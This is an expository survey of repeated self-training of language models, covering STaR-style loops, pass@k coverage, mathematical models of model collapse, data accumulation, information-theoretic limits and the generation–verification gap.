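# Repeated self-training of language models: whether the gains compound across rounds

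## What a round of self-training is, and what it means for gains to compound

Self-training is a method for improving a language model with text that the model itself has written. The model answers many questions, some procedure selects the better answers, and the model trains on those. The improved model can then write the next batch, and the cycle can repeat. Part of the appeal is avoiding the expense of human labelling. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a single mathematics dataset for which people labelled about 800,000 individual reasoning steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces the idea that a machine could improve itself, with each improvement making the next one easier, to I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" argument. Gains from repeated self-training might compound in this way, but they might also stop after a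 few cycles, or the training might damage the model.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Because the draw is random, the model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network predicts a very large body of text well. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so it needs no example answers. A reward function scores what the model produces, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

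### One round, step by step

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a simple version of the loop that later work builds on. The loop starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known final answers but no worked solutions, and about ten worked solutions to show the model what reasoning should look like. One round then runs as follows.

1. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer for each question.
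2. A program compares the final answers with the answer key and keeps the reasoning that led to a match.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on what they kept.
4. The new model goes back to step 1.

They stopped when the scores levelled off. Step 2 doesn't check the reasoning, so a bad argument that reaches the right answer goes into the training data along with the good ones. A question the model never gets right adds nothing to that data, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each failed question, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried the same method in *Beyond Human Data* and found that it substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

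Singh and colleagues also describe a round mathematically, which shows where the stall comes from. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the current model gives answer y to question x, and let r(x,y) be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. Selecting the correct answers and fine-tuning on them pushes the next model towards a distribution proportional to r(x,y) × p(y|x). This target gives wrong answers zero probability and scales up the correct ones in proportion, so a correct solution that starts at zero stays there. If a model writes one correct solution 6% of the time and the only other correct solution 2% of the time, the target probabilities are 75% and 25%.

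On any single question, a round of self-training only changes how likely the model is to give each of the answers it could already produce. Any further gain has to come from generalisation, where training on the solved questions changes how the model responds to the unsolved ones. The dispute about compounding is largely about how much generalisation occurs.

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward is closely related to self-training in rounds, so evidence about one often bears on the other. According to Singh and colleagues, the main difference is that standard reinforcement learning keeps updating the model and samples from the latest version, whereas a round-based method samples a whole batch from a frozen model before training.

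Self-training is older than language models. Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) sorted 7,538 occurrences of "plant" into the living and the industrial sense, starting from 188 labelled using the clue words "life" and "manufacturing". A classifier trained on those, labelled the further cases it was most confident about, and trained again. Lee's *Pseudo-Label* later gave that name to labels produced this way in neural networks. Confidence matters because a classifier that labels everything at once and retrains ends up unchanged, and wrong labels that are accepted can lead to more wrong labels, as Amini, Feofanov and colleagues explain in *Self-Training* (2022). The other precursor came from games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber had a network learn the board game Hex by imitating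 a slow search through possible moves, then used the improved network to guide the next search. They called this expert iteration. According to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), the chess and Go program AlphaZero uses the same kind of search step. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for their work.

### How the experiments differ

Self-training usually filters the model's output before training on it. It belongs to a wider practice, iterated fine-tuning on synthetic data (text written by a model), in which each round's model trains on its predecessor's output, filtered or not. Results from unfiltered loops cannot be assumed to hold for filtered ones, or vice versa.

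The word "self" is not much of a guide either. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an iterative process that runs without continuous human supervision, and it explicitly allows teacher models and separate verifiers. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, complain that labels like "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" are applied to work with very different ambitions. It is more informative to compare experiments on four design choices.

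Self-training methods differ in where the questions come from. Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues used fixed sets of existing problems, which a model can exhaust. Sick and colleagues gave their model only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and had it write both the questions and the candidate answers. Researchers often call the model that writes the questions the questioner and the model that answers them the solver, though a single model can fill both roles. A questioner can keep writing harder questions as the solver improves, but it can also write questions that are ambiguous or paired with a wrong answer.

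The verifier is whatever decides which outputs to keep or reward. It may be a program that runs code or checks a proof, an answer key, a person, another model, or the model under training. When the model verifies its own outputs, a common method is to sample many answers and treat the most frequent one as correct, which makes it a pseudo-label in the older sense. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from formal checkers down to a model's unaided judgment of itself, and find that higher-ranked verifiers go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. Sick and colleagues work near the bottom of that scale. They keep a question only if the model reaches the same answer in a fresh context and when the question is reworded, and then discard questions that the model already answers the same way every time. This should catch badly posed questions, but it will not catch a misconception that the model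 holds consistently across wordings and expresses in only some of its samples.

Experiments also differ in whether each round restarts from the base model (the model from which the first round began) or continues from the latest one. Zelikman and colleagues restarted to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches and found similar scores on the tasks they trained for, but much better transfer to other tasks with restarts. With restarts, only the data pass from one round to the next, so damage to the weights cannot build up, and neither can any improvement that the kept answers don't reflect. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, restart when fine-tuning on correct solutions, but continue from the latest model when training it to prefer a correct solution over an incorrect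 one.

The last choice is whether to replace old data with new data or keep both. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained each round on that round's data alone, partly to make any deterioration visible. Anthony and colleagues discarded earlier data in the basic version of their method but pooled it with new data in another, because the search that produced it took a lot of computation. Zhong and colleagues mixed their original seed examples into every fine-tuning round to guard against deterioration. Pooling can also be combined with restarting. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes training fresh base models on data combined from every round and from models of several sizes.

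### What enters from outside

A closed loop receives no data or judgments from outside after it starts. Fresh data is any such input: human text, new questions, verdicts from a verifier or an environment, or another model's output.

Outside feedback varies greatly in how much information it gives the model. A right-or-wrong verdict on one answer carries at most one bit, though the model may not have been able to supply that bit itself. A worked solution from a stronger model carries a good deal of that model's skill. Strozzi objects that most self-improvement experiments involve a stronger teacher at some point, so nobody can tell whether the gain came from the self-training loop or from the teacher.

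Descriptions of a method can leave out these inputs. Zhong and colleagues describe self-improvement as training "without external supervision". But in their preliminary experiments on medical exam questions, the model first learned from 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model, and its own solutions were then selected using an answer key. By the definitions above, that loop uses another model's output at the start and fresh verdicts at each selection step. The design is legitimate, but its results are not evidence of what a model can do alone.

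Sick and colleagues write that across successive training methods, external supervision is "relocated rather than removed". Ordinary fine-tuning needs reference solutions, reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs the correct answers, and distillation (training a model to match another model's predictions) needs a stronger teacher. Their own loop uses about as little external supervision as possible, since the topic names are its only task-specific input.

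### Counting what a model can reach

A model's test score usually measures how often its single answer is right. This score misses problems the model solves only occasionally. Selection relies on those occasional successes, so a second measure is needed, pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its samples, one sample fails with probability 0.98, and k independent samples all fail with probability 0.98^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.98^k, which is 2% for k = 1, 15% for k = 8, and about 73% for k = 64. The model can solve the problem, but someone who samples it only once will rarely get a solution. The model's pass@k is the average of these chances over all the problems in a test.

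In practice the true success rate, 2% here, is unknown. Using an observed rate in the formula gives estimates that are consistently too low, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The standard remedy is to draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k of the n samples, picked without replacement, include at least one success. That chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

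*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage. The two can differ widely. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a coding model repaired 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, with no further training. A self-training loop that raised the single-attempt score from 15.9% to 40% would look impressive, but it might not have taught the model to repair anything it couldn't already repair given enough attempts.

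Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage. In one set of probability problems discussed in *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), the answers take only 30 different values, and a base model given 8,192 attempts reaches a perfect score. Random guessing among 30 values would find the right answer within 64 tries about 89% of the time. Large-k comparisons are therefore much more informative for proofs and programs, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, than for questions with short numerical answers.

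### Four ways a loop can turn out

Model collapse is a loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on unselected model output. Some authors, such as Zhong and colleagues, use the term more loosely and apply it to loops that do select. Saturation is the point at which further rounds bring no measurable gain. *ImProver 2* (2026) reports a typical case in a model that learns to tidy up formal mathematical proofs. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and performance levelled off or slipped back in later rounds.

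Amplification and compounding describe what the gains consist of, so a loop may show either one and then saturate. The definitions come from Strozzi's experiment with a small program-writing model. Amplification means gains that make existing abilities more reliable but stay within the boundary of what the base model can reach with many samples. Much of it is sharpening, in which training moves probability towards good answers the model could already produce. Compounding means gains that speed up from round to round, or that carry the model past that boundary.

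Accelerating gains are the weaker of the two signs of compounding. Suppose a model scores 2%, 5%, 13%, 29% and 53% over successive rounds. The odds of a correct answer grow by roughly the same factor each round, yet the gains rise from 3 points to 8, 16 and 24. Any steady process that starts from a low score will show this pattern when measured in percentages. Gains that shrink as the score nears 100% are no better evidence against compounding, because there is less left to gain.

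Crossing the boundary is a better test, but pass@1 cannot show it. In a hypothetical example, two loops start from the same base model, and in both, pass@1 rises from 30% to 40%, then 46%, then 49%. The loops look identical on these figures alone. The next step is to add a second column of figures, also invented.

| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 30% | 70% |
| Loop A after three rounds | 49% | 62% |
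| Loop B after three rounds | 49% | 81% |

Loop A has amplified abilities the base model already had. Its model is right more often on the first try, but it solves fewer problems than the base model when each gets 64 tries, because its samples have become more alike.

Loop B looks like compounding, and it would probably count under the reasoning in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). By that reasoning, training that only makes a model more efficient gives it a lead that is largest at small k and closes as k grows, while a lead that widens with k points to new ability. But the comparison here stops at k = 64, which may be too early. If the base model solves a problem in 0.5% of samples, it has only a 27% chance of solving it within 64 tries. If training raises that 0.5% to 50%, the trained model will almost always solve the problem within 64 tries, and its lead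 will be wider at k = 64 than at k = 1, even though the base model could already solve the problem. At k = 1,024, the base model would solve it 99% of the time. Loop B's eleven-point lead could therefore still come from making rare successes more common. If the base model climbs to 85% at k = 1,024, this amplification is enough to explain the lead. If it levels off near 72%, loop B has learned to solve problems that the base model could not.

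## Mathematical models of retraining on unchecked output

The simplest loop to analyse has no verifier. In each round, the model generates some data and a new model trains on all of it. If the new model copied its predecessor's distribution exactly, nothing would change between rounds. But it trains on only a finite sample, whose frequencies rarely match the predecessor's probabilities.

Suppose a particular rare word makes up one in every thousand words a model writes. A sample of 1,000 words will miss it about 37% of the time. A new model that matches the frequencies in that sample gives the word zero probability, so neither it nor any model trained on its output will write the word again. If the word had instead appeared too often in the sample, a later sample could have brought its frequency back down.

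Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) extended this reasoning to the long run in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. If no outside text is added, words disappear until only one is left, and each word's chance of being the last equals its share of the original text. They call the loss of rare items early model collapse. In late collapse, the distribution has narrowed and barely resembles the original.

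### The repeatedly refitted Gaussian

Shumailov and colleagues' other main example uses a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which is completely described by its mean (its centre) and its variance (a measure of its spread). The loop draws M numbers from a Gaussian with variance σ², estimates the mean and variance from them, draws M new numbers from a Gaussian with the estimated mean and variance, and repeats.

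Each estimate of the mean misses the previous one by a random amount, with a variance of about σ²/M. The next round starts from the wrong place and adds its own miss, and nothing pulls the estimate back, so the mean drifts in a random walk. In the supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the expected squared distance between the original curve and the fitted one, counting errors in both centre and spread, comes to roughly

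1.5σ² × (1/M₀ + 1/M₁ + … + 1/Mₙ),

where Mᵢ is the sample size in round i. With 1,000 samples in every round, the distance is 0.0015σ² after the first fit and 0.15σ² after the hundredth, and it keeps growing. To keep the sum finite, sample sizes have to grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, and even then the early errors remain.

The tails vanish for a different reason. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, but in a typical run the variance still shrinks. Suppose the factor were either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. One round of each would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance, while a few runs with many 1.5s would keep the average up. The real factors are much closer to 1 when samples are large, so the variance shrinks more slowly. Shumailov and colleagues prove that it still goes to zero with probability 1, even as the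 expected distance from the original goes to infinity. The model ends up producing nearly the same output every time, and that output may be far from the original centre.

Collapse can be slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the spread of a refitted Gaussian disappears over a number of rounds roughly proportional to the sample size, so a loop with a million samples per round would need something like a million rounds. A word's survival depends on how often it appeared in the original text. If it appeared λ times, its chance of lasting k rounds is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that appeared 1,000 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting 1,000 rounds. By their more exact formula, a word that appeared once has about a 16% chance of lasting ten. Sampling error alone would take a very long time to ruin a model's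 command of common language, but it could remove much of its rare knowledge within a few rounds.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Both examples discard each round's data after the next model trains on it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analyzed what happens when the data accumulate instead. They used linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d input features. The first model trains on T real examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². It then labels the same inputs with its predictions plus new noise of the same variance, and the next model trains on those labels. The added noise represents the randomness in a language model's sampling.

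If each new batch replaces the last, the nth model has an error of

n × σ²d/(T − d − 1),

as Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already proved. The fraction is the first model's error, so the hundredth model is 100 times as far off as the first. If the batches accumulate, the multiplier n becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². The batch from round i makes up a share 1/i of the pool when it enters, so its noise moves the fitted weights only 1/i as far, and the squared error by 1/i². The multiplier is 1.635 after 100 rounds and never passes π²/6, about 1.645.

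Accumulation both enlarges the training pool and keeps the real data in it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe an intermediate case that separates these two effects. The round-i model trains on i × T examples, as many as under accumulation, but its immediate predecessor generated all of them. The multiplier after n rounds is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 after 100 rounds and has no upper limit. In this case, extra synthetic data slows the damage but doesn't stop it.

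Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound from linear regression to a large family of standard statistical models, provided the datasets are large. They note that the bound is surprising, since by round G the real data are only 1/G of the pool. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that with replaced data the regression error diverges with probability 1, so the growth in average error isn't due to a few disastrous runs.

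Whether a ceiling of 1.645 counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" only for error that grows without limit. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, use it for loops that end up worse than they started, and by that standard accumulation alone still leads to collapse. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. It also criticizes many prominent papers for assuming that developers delete all earlier data after every round, which is not how companies build their datasets.

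### How much fresh data a loop needs

Bakshi and Chakraborty set out to find when a loop gets better. They reduce a language model to a table of probabilities for the next token after a given context. The first model takes its probabilities from the frequencies in n₀ real samples. In each later round t, the new model does the same with nₜ new samples and discards the old ones. Each new sample comes from the true distribution with probability αₜ and from the previous model otherwise, and nobody can tell which is which. So αₜ is the fresh share of the round's data. The error Rₜ is the squared difference between the model's probability and the true probability, added up over all the tokens and averaged over the luck of the sampling. It obeys the recurrence

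Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ) R₀ + ((nₜ − 1)/nₜ)(1 − αₜ)² Rₜ₋₁.

The first term is new sampling error. R₀ is the error from n₀ real samples, and sampling error is inversely proportional to sample size, so a round with twice as many samples adds half as much error. The second term is inherited error. The previous model supplies a share 1 − αₜ of the data, so its errors are scaled by 1 − αₜ and their squares by (1 − αₜ)². The factor (nₜ − 1)/nₜ corrects for the smaller sampling error of a narrower distribution and is close to 1 for large samples.

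If the sample size n and the fresh share α stay the same in every round, the error settles at R₀ / (1 − ((n − 1)/n)(1 − α)²). The table gives this limit for n = 1,000. The last column shows the error of a model trained only on one round's fresh samples.

| Fresh share | Limiting error (multiple of R₀) | Fresh samples alone (multiple of R₀) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,000 | no data |
| 1% | 48 | 100 |
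| 10% | 5.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2 |

The figure of 1,000 is the error of a model that always writes the same token, so it matches the end state that Shumailov and colleagues derived. Without fresh data, the loop approaches that state slowly, and the error is about 11 times R₀ after ten rounds and about 630 times R₀ after a thousand.

The first 1% of fresh data makes by far the largest difference, and its effect grows with sample size. At a million samples per round, the limit is a million times R₀ without fresh data and about 50 times R₀ with 1% fresh data. The limit with 1% fresh data is only slightly higher than at n = 1,000, because for large n it depends only on the fresh share.

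The synthetic data also reduce error in this set-up. With a 10% share of fresh data, each round contains about 100 fresh samples, which on their own would give ten times the initial error. Adding 900 samples from the previous model lowers this to 5.2 times, because that model's output still reflects the fresh samples of earlier rounds, which the loop has discarded.

Even so, no row of the table falls below 1. With a fixed sample size, a steady supply of fresh data limits the damage but can't make a later model better than the first. Improvement also requires the sample size to grow. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that the error goes to zero if the fresh share stays above some fixed level and the sample size increases without limit.

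Suppose 10% of the data are fresh and the sample size doubles each round, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 and so on. Over the first five rounds of retraining, the squared error is 1.31, 1.31, 1.19, 1.02 and 0.86 times R₀. It rises at first because the second model inherits 81% of the first model's squared error and adds sampling error equal to 50% of R₀. It doesn't fall below R₀ until round five, so someone who stopped after two rounds would have concluded that the loop was harmful.

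With a 10% share of fresh data, the model would improve in every round only if the sample size grew more than fivefold each time. With 1% fresh data and a sample size that doubles each round, the error in the recurrence doesn't fall below R₀ until round 36, and that round alone would require about 69 trillion samples.

The comparison with fresh data alone also reverses when sample sizes grow. Round five of the 10% loop has 32,000 samples, of which about 3,200 are fresh. A model trained on just those 3,200 would have an error of 0.31 times R₀, against 0.86 for the mixture. The loop has improved only because the amount of real data grows, and the synthetic data reduce that improvement.

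Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed a loop that keeps all its data and adds a batch of fresh real and synthetic samples each round, with no labels to tell them apart. Each round refits a Gaussian to the whole pool. Because the pool accumulates, the batches don't have to grow for the estimates to converge on the truth. The estimates converge if real samples make up any fixed share of each batch above zero, or if that share falls to zero slowly enough. With batches of constant size, a share that falls like 1/ln t in round t is slow enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is too fast.

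The speed of convergence depends on how much of each batch is fresh. If more than half is fresh, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, as it would with purely real data. If the fresh share f is below half, the error falls in proportion to N^(−2f). Halving the error takes twice the data when all of it is real, 32 times the data when 10% is fresh, and about 10¹⁵ times when 1% is fresh, which is too slow to be of practical use. Turgeman and Tirer also calculate that, with a pool of a million samples and 5 to 10% of each batch fresh, identifying the real samples and training on them alone would be equivalent to having about a thousand times as much data.

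### Why accumulation alone cannot improve the model

In the token model, Bakshi and Chakraborty show that without fresh data, the error still settles above R₀ even if the loop keeps all its data and adds ever larger synthetic batches. Keeping the original data limits the harm, but the first model has already learned all it can from that data.

They also give a more general argument. Let D₀ be the original data and D₁ the data for the next round, generated by a model trained on D₀. Everything D₁ contains about the true distribution came from D₀, and the rest is sampling noise. Any method of training on D₁ could in principle be applied to every synthetic dataset the first model might have produced, and the resulting models averaged. The averaged model depends only on D₀, because the sampling noise averages out. If the measure of error is convex, the averaged model's error is no higher than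 the average error of the individual models. So for any method that uses the synthetic data, there is one that does at least as well on average without it. The argument still holds if D₁ includes a copy of D₀, so it also covers accumulation.

A neural network's error isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to averaging the weights of language models. Averaging their predicted probabilities avoids this problem, since the usual training loss is convex in the probabilities. The more serious limitation is that the theorem only proves that a better method exists, and the first model may not have used it.

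Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, study linear regression with more weights than training examples, where the first model fits the noise in its labels along with the signal. In each later round, the current model labels a new set of inputs without adding any noise, and the next model trains only on those labels. Each new model loses some of the noise and some of the signal that the previous one had learned. If the inputs vary much more in the direction that carries the signal than in other directions, the models lose the noise before the signal.

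Suppose there are twice as many weights as examples, the signal direction has 25 times the variance of any other, and the signal strength and noise variance are both 1. Their formulas then give the first model an error of 1.07 and the next five models errors of 0.69, 0.62, 0.71, 0.91 and 1.18. Two rounds of self-training cut the error by more than 40%, but after five rounds the model is worse than the first one. With enough further rounds, it loses the signal completely and predicts zero for every input.

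This is a real gain from unchecked self-training, with no new labels. It doesn't contradict Bakshi and Chakraborty, because the first model used its data poorly. Ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks all the weights towards zero, removes some of the same noise in a single fit, although Wu and colleagues find that self-training can beat it when the signal direction is strong. The gain also can't compound, because there is only so much noise to remove and every further round removes some signal.

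### What these models leave out

Squared error can make very different models look alike. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that each spread their probability evenly over half of the possible outcomes, with no outcomes in common. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the squared differences between their probabilities add up to only 0.00008. By the Fisher–Rao distance, which is designed for probability distributions, the two models are as far apart as any two can be.

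A loop needs more human data by this stricter measure, though how much more is unclear. Marchi and colleagues prove that a certain ratio of human to synthetic data is sufficient, but that ratio grows at least as fast as the square of the number of outcomes. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that means billions of human samples for every synthetic one. This worst-case guarantee is far too cautious to use as an estimate, but it is a reason not to treat the multiples of R₀ above as a general measure of damage.

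Marchi and colleagues include another source of error besides sampling, the temperature setting, which controls how strongly a model favours its more likely outputs. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares its probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the more likely one rises to 94% after one round of perfect copying and 99.6% after two, so the model collapses even with unlimited samples.

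If a model can't represent the true distribution exactly, fresh data may not fully return it to that distribution. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines this problem in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Truncation, an approximation in that process, is enough by itself to make the model drift progressively further from the real data, even when every round includes a fixed share of fresh samples. Turgeman and Tirer saw a possibly related effect when they trained a small image generator in rounds. With a large share of synthetic data, its quality rose above the starting level and then plateaued, which their Gaussian theory doesn't predict. They suggest that the simple model and training method may explain this.

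The token model also treats every context separately, so learning about one context has no effect on any other. It therefore leaves out generalisation, which any further gain from self-training depends on.

A bigger gap, for the question of compounding, is that nearly all of this theory makes imitation the goal, so the best possible result is a perfect copy of the original distribution. Suppose people answer some question correctly 30% of the time. A model that has collapsed to the wrong answer has a squared error, summed over right and wrong answers, of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A model that has learned to answer correctly 90% of the time has a squared error of 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, which is four times as large even though the model improved.

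None of these loops selects its outputs, either. Bakshi and Chakraborty's argument against accumulation holds only if the new data contain no information about the truth beyond what the original data contained. A verifier that rejects wrong answers breaks that condition, because each verdict can add information about which outputs are correct. Bakshi and Chakraborty name human feedback and curation of synthetic data as sources of new information that their framework doesn't cover.

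## Mathematical models of retraining on checked output

Bakshi and Chakraborty's case against accumulation is closely related to a common objection to self-training, which is that a loop cannot learn anything it didn't already know. The objection rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average number of bits that B reveals about A. Let M be some fact about the world, D the data a learner has, and Y anything the learner computes from D, with or without random choices along the way. The theorem states that

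I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D).

Synthetic text and any model trained on it both count as Y. The last model in a closed loop can't contain more information about the world than the first model and the original data did, however many rounds the loop runs.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, combine this theorem with a point about the training objective. If a new model R learns to predict the output of an old model Q, its expected loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The entropy H(Q) doesn't depend on R. The divergence D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are identical, so the loss is lowest when R copies Q exactly. In practice, sampling error will move R away from Q, but not in any useful direction. Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-imitation is not a way to improve a model, and that a loop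 needs some standard of success that doesn't come from its own output.

The paper first appeared in January 2026, and a later version withdraws two claims as too strong. The first was that the share of outside data must stay above some fixed level in every round. In the paper's simplest model, which has no sampling error, a share that falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on removes 99% of the initial error in 99 rounds. The second was that a preference for short programs as explanations could get around the data-processing inequality. The later version also exempts loops with an independent check, such as a proof checker's verdict or the measured running time of a program.

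### What verdicts and computation can add

A verifier outside the loop answers the objection directly, because its verdicts are fresh data. If a share p of the model's answers pass, a yes-or-no verdict carries on average at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. A thousand verdicts therefore supply up to 1,000 bits on questions that the model gets right half of the time, but only about 80 bits on questions that it almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. These are upper limits, since a model that can partly predict the verdicts learns less from them.

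The verifier's own content sets another limit. A proof checker is a short program, and its verdicts on a million proofs can't add more information, in this sense, than its code and the list of theorems contain. Yet a model can learn a great deal from those verdicts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points to the same puzzle in AlphaZero, which learned megabytes of chess knowledge from a short set of rules.

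The puzzle arises because the data-processing inequality counts everything that follows from a learner's data as already known, however much computation it would take to work out. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of zeros that contains a single 1. If the list has 1,024 entries, specifying the position of the 1 takes 10 bits, and the list contains all 10 from the start. A learner that has read half of the list has on average only 5.5 of those bits, and it gains the other 4.5 by reading the rest, although the list hasn't changed.

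Finzi and colleagues turn this into a measure, which they call epiplexity. Take every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T, and pick the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes the total, and it measures how much structure a learner with this time limit can extract. The remaining bits look random to that learner, even if a slower method could predict them.

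By this measure, computation can create information. The simplest case is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from random bits. If such generators exist, as cryptographers generally assume, the output has more random-looking bits than the seed, by nearly the full difference in their lengths. But the added bits are only noise, so a learner gains nothing from them.

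Finzi and colleagues looked for useful structure using cellular automata, rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned all there was to learn, and under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they kept improving, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally long and take the same amount of computing, so the same amount of computation can produce learnable structure, noise or something trivial.

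This weakens the objection for closed loops too, including those in which a model judges its own answers, but it doesn't show that any particular loop will work. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, and Finzi and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with a given task. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Wei Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to loops in which one model writes, solves and checks its own problems. They accept that such a loop can turn apparent noise into usable structure, but argue that finite information still bounds it unless it keeps taking in outside material. A finite bound can still be very high. For example, a page of axioms already contains, in the sense of the data-processing inequality, every theorem that follows from it.

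### The generation–verification gap

A closed loop can improve only if the model's judgment adds something to its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f on some task. A verifier g gives each answer y to question x a score u(x,y), and a function w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution f_w, in which

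f_w(y|x) is proportional to f(y|x) × w(u(x,y)).

The gap is the difference that this makes to the score:

gap(f,g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

In self-improvement without outside help, f and g are the same model. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 40% of the time and, when checking its answers, accept 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would accept 32 correct and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers would be correct and the gap would be 24 points. If it accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

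Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the gain that was still possible. Here the gain is 24 points out of a possible 60, so the relative gap is 0.4. This measure makes it easier to compare strong and weak models, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can't gain more than one point.

Training then has to transfer the gain to the model. Song and colleagues show that each round raises the score by at least the gap minus the update error, which is the difference between the trained model's score and that of the reweighted answers. They add that a score can rise for uninteresting reasons, such as the model learning the answer format that a test expects.

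Accuracy in later rounds depends on whether the verifier's errors are random or consistent. Suppose they are random, and any wrong answer has a 30% chance of being accepted each time. If training reproduces the accepted answers exactly and the acceptance rates stay the same, accuracy on the question rises from 40% to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. If the verifier instead always accepts the same wrong answers, the model gives only accepted answers after one round, so filtering again removes nothing and accuracy stays at 64%.

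Real verifiers presumably make both kinds of mistake. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds. Consistent errors would produce this result, though the answers also became less varied. Any further gain would have to come from a change in the verifier's judgment or from generalisation across questions.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) answer the data-processing objection by arguing that self-improvement is a matter of computation. A model may hold knowledge that is hard to extract by ordinary sampling, and training can make it easier to reach. In their theory, this knowledge is the single answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

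A model's most probable answer can be hard to find because the model writes one token at a time. For example, a model might start its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over five continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 12%. After B, it chooses one continuation 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. The most probable answer starts with B, but a program that always picks the most likely next token will start with A and miss it. The model can act as its own verifier because computing the probability of a given answer is easy, while finding the most probable answer is intractable in the worst case.

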